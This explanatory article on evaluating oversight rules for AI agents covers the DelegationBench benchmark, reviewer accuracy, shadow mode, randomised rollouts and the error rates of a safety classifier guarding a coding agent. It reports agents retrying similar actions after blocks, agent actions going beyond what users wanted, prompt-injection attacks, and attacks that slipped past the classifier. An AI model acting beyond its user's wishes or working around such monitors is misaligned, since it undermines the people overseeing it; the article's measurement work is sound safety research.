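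Both numbers come from a test of one agent at one company in one month, but the claim covers every agent, company and month. The 72% accounts only for random variation in which March claims the team sampled. The "about a third" would drop to 4% at a company where only 1% of claims are bad, even if the rule worked just as well there. The claim also omits the review rate, and a catch rate means little without it.

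Testing the rule on more claims from March would not show that it generalises across companies. To be 95% confident that the rule reaches its pass mark at nine or more companies in ten, the team would need it to pass at all of 29 randomly chosen companies, with enough labelled claims at each to tell a pass from a failure. The result would still apply only to the agents and the period tested.

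## Does a good offline score show how the system will behave in use?

Even a test on the right claims can mislead if the rule changes what happens next. An agent may act differently after someone interrupts it, and reviewers may do worse work when the rule sends them more cases. A test on saved claims captures these effects only if they could have occurred when the team recorded the claims.

### Which rules can a tester replay?

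As in the clinical audits, a tester can replay saved runs under any threshold if the rule acts only after the agent has finished. The refund rule meets this condition if it checks the agent's confidence once, after the agent has decided whether to pay.

Replay fails when a rule interrupts unfinished work. If a rule makes the refund agent check with a reviewer before contacting a courier, the reviewer may tell it to ask the customer for a photograph instead. The rest of the claim then depends on a photograph that isn't in the saved run. Chatrath and colleagues say testers must run or simulate each candidate rule of this kind.

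Saved runs are still useful up to the first point where the new rule would decide differently from the rule used when they were recorded. Runs recorded without interruptions therefore show how many claims a new rule would interrupt at least once. They don't show how many more interruptions would follow or how those claims would end.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that checks a coding agent's risky actions before they run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of real actions from employees' sessions. If blocks were independent, the chance that it would block any given three harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million.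 But an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar, so only live sessions can show how often a person has to step in.

### A keyword rule that beat eight models

*DelegationBench* compares how models judge a proposed action with what they do when they have to act. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. The model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

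Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios without seeing the models' answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 on the choice among all four responses. At least two students agreed on 149 scenarios, and the study uses those majority labels as its reference.

Of the 156 scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. A model counts as responding to a pair if it acts less often in the scenario where the feature gives more reason to check.

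The study also includes a keyword rule, which its author wrote after seeing the benchmark. The rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The author could fit the rule to the test, so it is meant as a counterexample and does not compete fairly with the models. The table shows its results beside those of seven models.

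| | Agreement with the students | Pairs responded to, of 48 | Largest shift between question formats | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 22 | 23.8 points | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 24 | 17.1 points | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Keyword rule | 69.1% | 9 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 27 | 11.7 points | 32.5% | 20.0% |
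| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 29 | 4.2 points | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 34 | 17.5 points | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 27 | 8.3 points | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 27 | 52.5 points | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The keyword rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

### What matched pairs can and can't test

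Matched pairs can expose a rule that relies on a shortcut. Suppose most refunds to gift cards need a human because the company can't reverse them, and a rule escalates any claim that contains the words "gift card". On ordinary claims, the rule may match nearly every label. A tester takes one gift-card claim and writes a second version in which the company can cancel the card for 30 days. If only the first version needs a human, the rule gets the second wrong because it escalates both. Testing more ordinary claims wouldn't reveal this problem if almost all the gift-card refunds in them were irreversible.

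In *DelegationBench*, noticing the changed feature could do little to raise a model's agreement with the students' labels, because those labels seldom changed with it. In the 44 pairs where both versions had a majority label, the number labelled "act" fell by only three from one version to the other. This helps explain how a rule that ignored most of the changes could score 69.1%.

It also means that a model can respond to the difference within a pair without being right. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user asked for the move in the first version, but in the second only asked to hear about calendar conflicts. Every model stopped acting in the second version, while most of the students still chose "act". Many users would probably side with the models, in which case a sensible decision lowered the models' agreement with the students. The students' own votes moved in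 the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs.

The count of pairs also favors inconsistent models. A model that tossed a coin each time would act less often in the intended version of about 38% of pairs, or 18 of 48, since any drop over five trials counts. That is twice the score of the keyword rule, which can't benefit from luck because it always gives the same answer on repeated trials. Qwen responded to the most pairs but was also the least consistent model. In the 12 pairs that made a mistake more serious, the rate of acting fell by an average of 42 points for both Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Qwen gets credit for ten pairs and Sol for seven. The average size of the change is therefore worth reporting alongside the count.

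A pair shows the effect of a factor only if nothing else changes. In 13 of the 24 pairs about cost or reversibility, something else also changed, such as whether the task could succeed at all. Without these faulty pairs, the effect of a higher cost fell from 42 to 12 points for Sol and rose from 65 to 100 points for Opus 4.8.

Even perfect pairs wouldn't test whether the threshold is in the right place. An agent that acts on all reversible refunds and 80% of irreversible ones responds in the right direction but may still act far too often. Pairs also cover only the features their author thought to vary, and they don't show how common each kind of case is in real use. A refund team would therefore need both pairs and a random sample of claims.

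### Judging an action and taking it

The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the scenario stays the same. *DelegationBench* gave the models 48 of its scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent, including a different order of options, a shorter version and an open-ended question. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting changed by 52.5 points between the original wording and one written like a policy. A refund team that tests its agent with one confidence prompt and deploys it with another could see this kind of change.

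In another test, the models had to carry out the same 48 scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looked the most cautious from its judgements alone, choosing to ask in 47.5% of them. When it had to act, it asked in 4.2% of runs, compared with 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The study doesn't identify the cause. The second test hid the proposed action, changed the answer format and never mentioned permission, and any of these changes could have made the models ask less often. Some models may also have found a milder action that needed no permission, but this was rare among calls to the proposed tool. Two reviewers judged that about 94% and 96% of those calls did what the original proposal would have done.

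Asking a human also doesn't guarantee an answer that settles the matter. In 227 runs that ended with a question, the researchers replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" and let the agent continue. The agent took the action after 117 of the 120 questions that a yes could fully answer, but after only 65 of the other 107, which offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for facts. A test that stopped at the question would have counted all 227 as successful handovers.

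Clear rules seem to remove much of the difficulty. When a written policy determined the right answer, the study's three models scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where the agent should act and cases where it should ask. The gaps appeared when the instruction didn't make clear whether the agent had permission. Their exact sizes may not carry over to a refund agent, because the scenarios are few and synthetic, the simulated tools kept no record of earlier actions, and three technically trained students don't represent a company's customers well.

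### Measuring the reviewers

Reviewers' success rate needs testing too. READY's clinical test assumed a rate of 0.9, but a team can measure it by having reviewers handle the escalated held-out claims and checking the results. Each claim scores 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, whether the agent or a reviewer handled it, so an ordinary binomial bound applies to the whole system's success rate.

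The test should give reviewers the claims that the rule escalates. Suppose reviewers correct 85% of wrong settlements and leave 98% of sound ones alone. On 250 claims drawn at random, of which 25 are wrong, they would get 96.7% right. The 250 claims that the refund rule escalates include 80 wrong ones, and at the same rates the reviewers would get 93.8% of those 250 right. The estimated reliability of the whole system is 97.2% with the first figure and 96.5% with the second, so only the first estimate meets the company's 97% target.

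People's skill can also change with what the AI tells them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that the statement was true.

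In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. The AI alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so a company should send a case to a person only when V(x) is higher than both. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when x was 0.5.

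Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose a policy that lets the AI decide when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and sends the remaining cases to people along with that probability. They predicted the accuracy of this policy and four alternatives, then tested all five on new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy with new participants |
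|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No probability for the individual case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three broad levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No probability for the individual case | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The chosen policy ranked first, beating the AI alone (73.3%) by 1.6 points. This is a much stronger test than recalculating accuracy from the first group's answers, because new people worked under each policy. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that all five predictions were exactly right (p = 0.010), although none was off by more than 1.6 points.

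The predictions were furthest off in two conditions. When people decided every case with the AI's probability in view, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than in the first stage, even though the policy was the same. The second-stage sessions were longer, and participants worked faster. When people were not shown the AI's probability for the individual case, they did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. A refund team could make the same kind of error by measuring reviewers on one mix of claims and then sending them a different mix.

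Predictions based on how people perform without AI help would have been worse. For statements in the lowest of the three broad levels, the predicted accuracy would have been 61%, but people who saw the level got 73% right. It is uncertain whether the same holds for trained refund reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants relied too much on their own information, whereas an earlier study found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information.

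The experiment didn't vary workload, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence about its effect. In that study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one of the permission prompts they saw showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline may partly be because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they were more likely to reach 50. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than people doing real work.

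If reviewers do tire in this way, a stricter threshold can raise costs without correcting more errors. Suppose refund reviewers correct 85% of the wrong settlements they see when they handle 250 claims, but only 75% when they handle 400. A threshold that escalates 80 wrong settlements among 250 claims would lead to 68 corrections, and a stricter one that escalates 90 among 400 would lead to 67 or 68. The 150 extra reviews would cost the company £600. If the company assumed a fixed success rate, it would expect the stricter threshold to correct more errors.

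### Silent running and randomised rollout

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the agent and its rule process live claims and the system records what they would have done, but staff still decide every claim without using that output. The hospitals that tested a sepsis model without showing clinicians its scores used this method. For the refund team, a month of silent running would give the review rate on current claims, including those with missing records that a tidy test set might leave out. A random audit of the agent's proposals would give the catch rate, and the agent's mistakes would not affect customers.

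Silent running can't show what reviewers would do with escalated claims, because they never receive them. It also can't test an agent that has to write to customers beyond its first message, because no customer will reply.

A randomised rollout fills these gaps by sending a random share of live claims to the new process. The team then compares final outcomes, such as the share of claims settled wrongly, which it has to check the same way in both groups. If the old process gets 3% of claims wrong and the new one 2%, the team needs about 3,800 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team can start by sending a smaller share of claims to the new process and decide in advance which results would make it stop the rollout.

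Sharing reviewers between the two groups complicates the trial's design. Suppose the old rule sends 25% of claims to review and the new one sends 35%. If the company splits claims evenly between the rules but all reviewers work from one queue, that queue receives 30% of all claims. The trial then doesn't show how well either rule would work at the load it would create if used alone.

The company could assign whole teams of reviewers instead, but results tend to be related among claims handled by the same team. With 200 claims per team and a correlation of 0.01, each group would need about 11,400 claims, or 57 teams, which is triple the sample, by the earlier formula for repeated runs. A company with only six teams might switch all of them between the two rules in randomly chosen weeks. The weeks would then be the sampling units, and a backlog from one week could still affect the next.

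### Auto mode's error rates

Published error rates from a rule's use on real traffic are useful because that traffic includes ordinary actions that test designers rarely think to write. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
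|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most unnecessary interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for safety but also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

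The 17% figure is probably too low for two other reasons. First, the developers used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so these are development cases. Second, the actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Those may also be harder for the classifier to catch. A random audit of allowed actions could find some of them.

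The 2026 comparison with human testers used different commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding a quick human check after the classifier would have caught few of its misses, at least with reviewers as inattentive as these testers.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also don't account for how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common with auto mode overall.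 Randomly assigning users and counting harm across all sessions would avoid both problems.

Outside organisations have also tested auto mode, though they worked with or for Anthropic. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. The attacks tried to make the agent obey instructions hidden in web pages or other content. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no such safeguard, so the test could show little about what auto mode added. The test also measured resistance to attackers, whereas the 52 real actions came from agents trying to help.

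### After the agent or the rule changes

A change can fix some failures and cause others. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the results on the separate set are better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks.

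A better agent can also change how much human review helps. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking system. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5% and would be 86.7% accurate, barely above the AI alone at 86.4%. No one has tested this prediction with participants. It assumes that people shown a given probability, such as 0.6, would do as well with the new model as they did with the old one. But the statements that a better model still can't classify confidently may also be harder for people.

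When the refund company upgrades its agent, its labels for whether each customer was owed a refund remain valid, because they don't depend on the agent. The team has to redo the labels for whether the agent would have settled each claim wrongly, by running the new agent on the old claims and comparing its decisions with the recorded answers. The old claims can still serve as a held-out set if nobody used them to choose the new agent or adjust the rule. The reviewers' old results are harder to reuse, because the new agent will make different mistakes and escalate different claims. The team should measure how well reviewers do on a sample of the new escalations.
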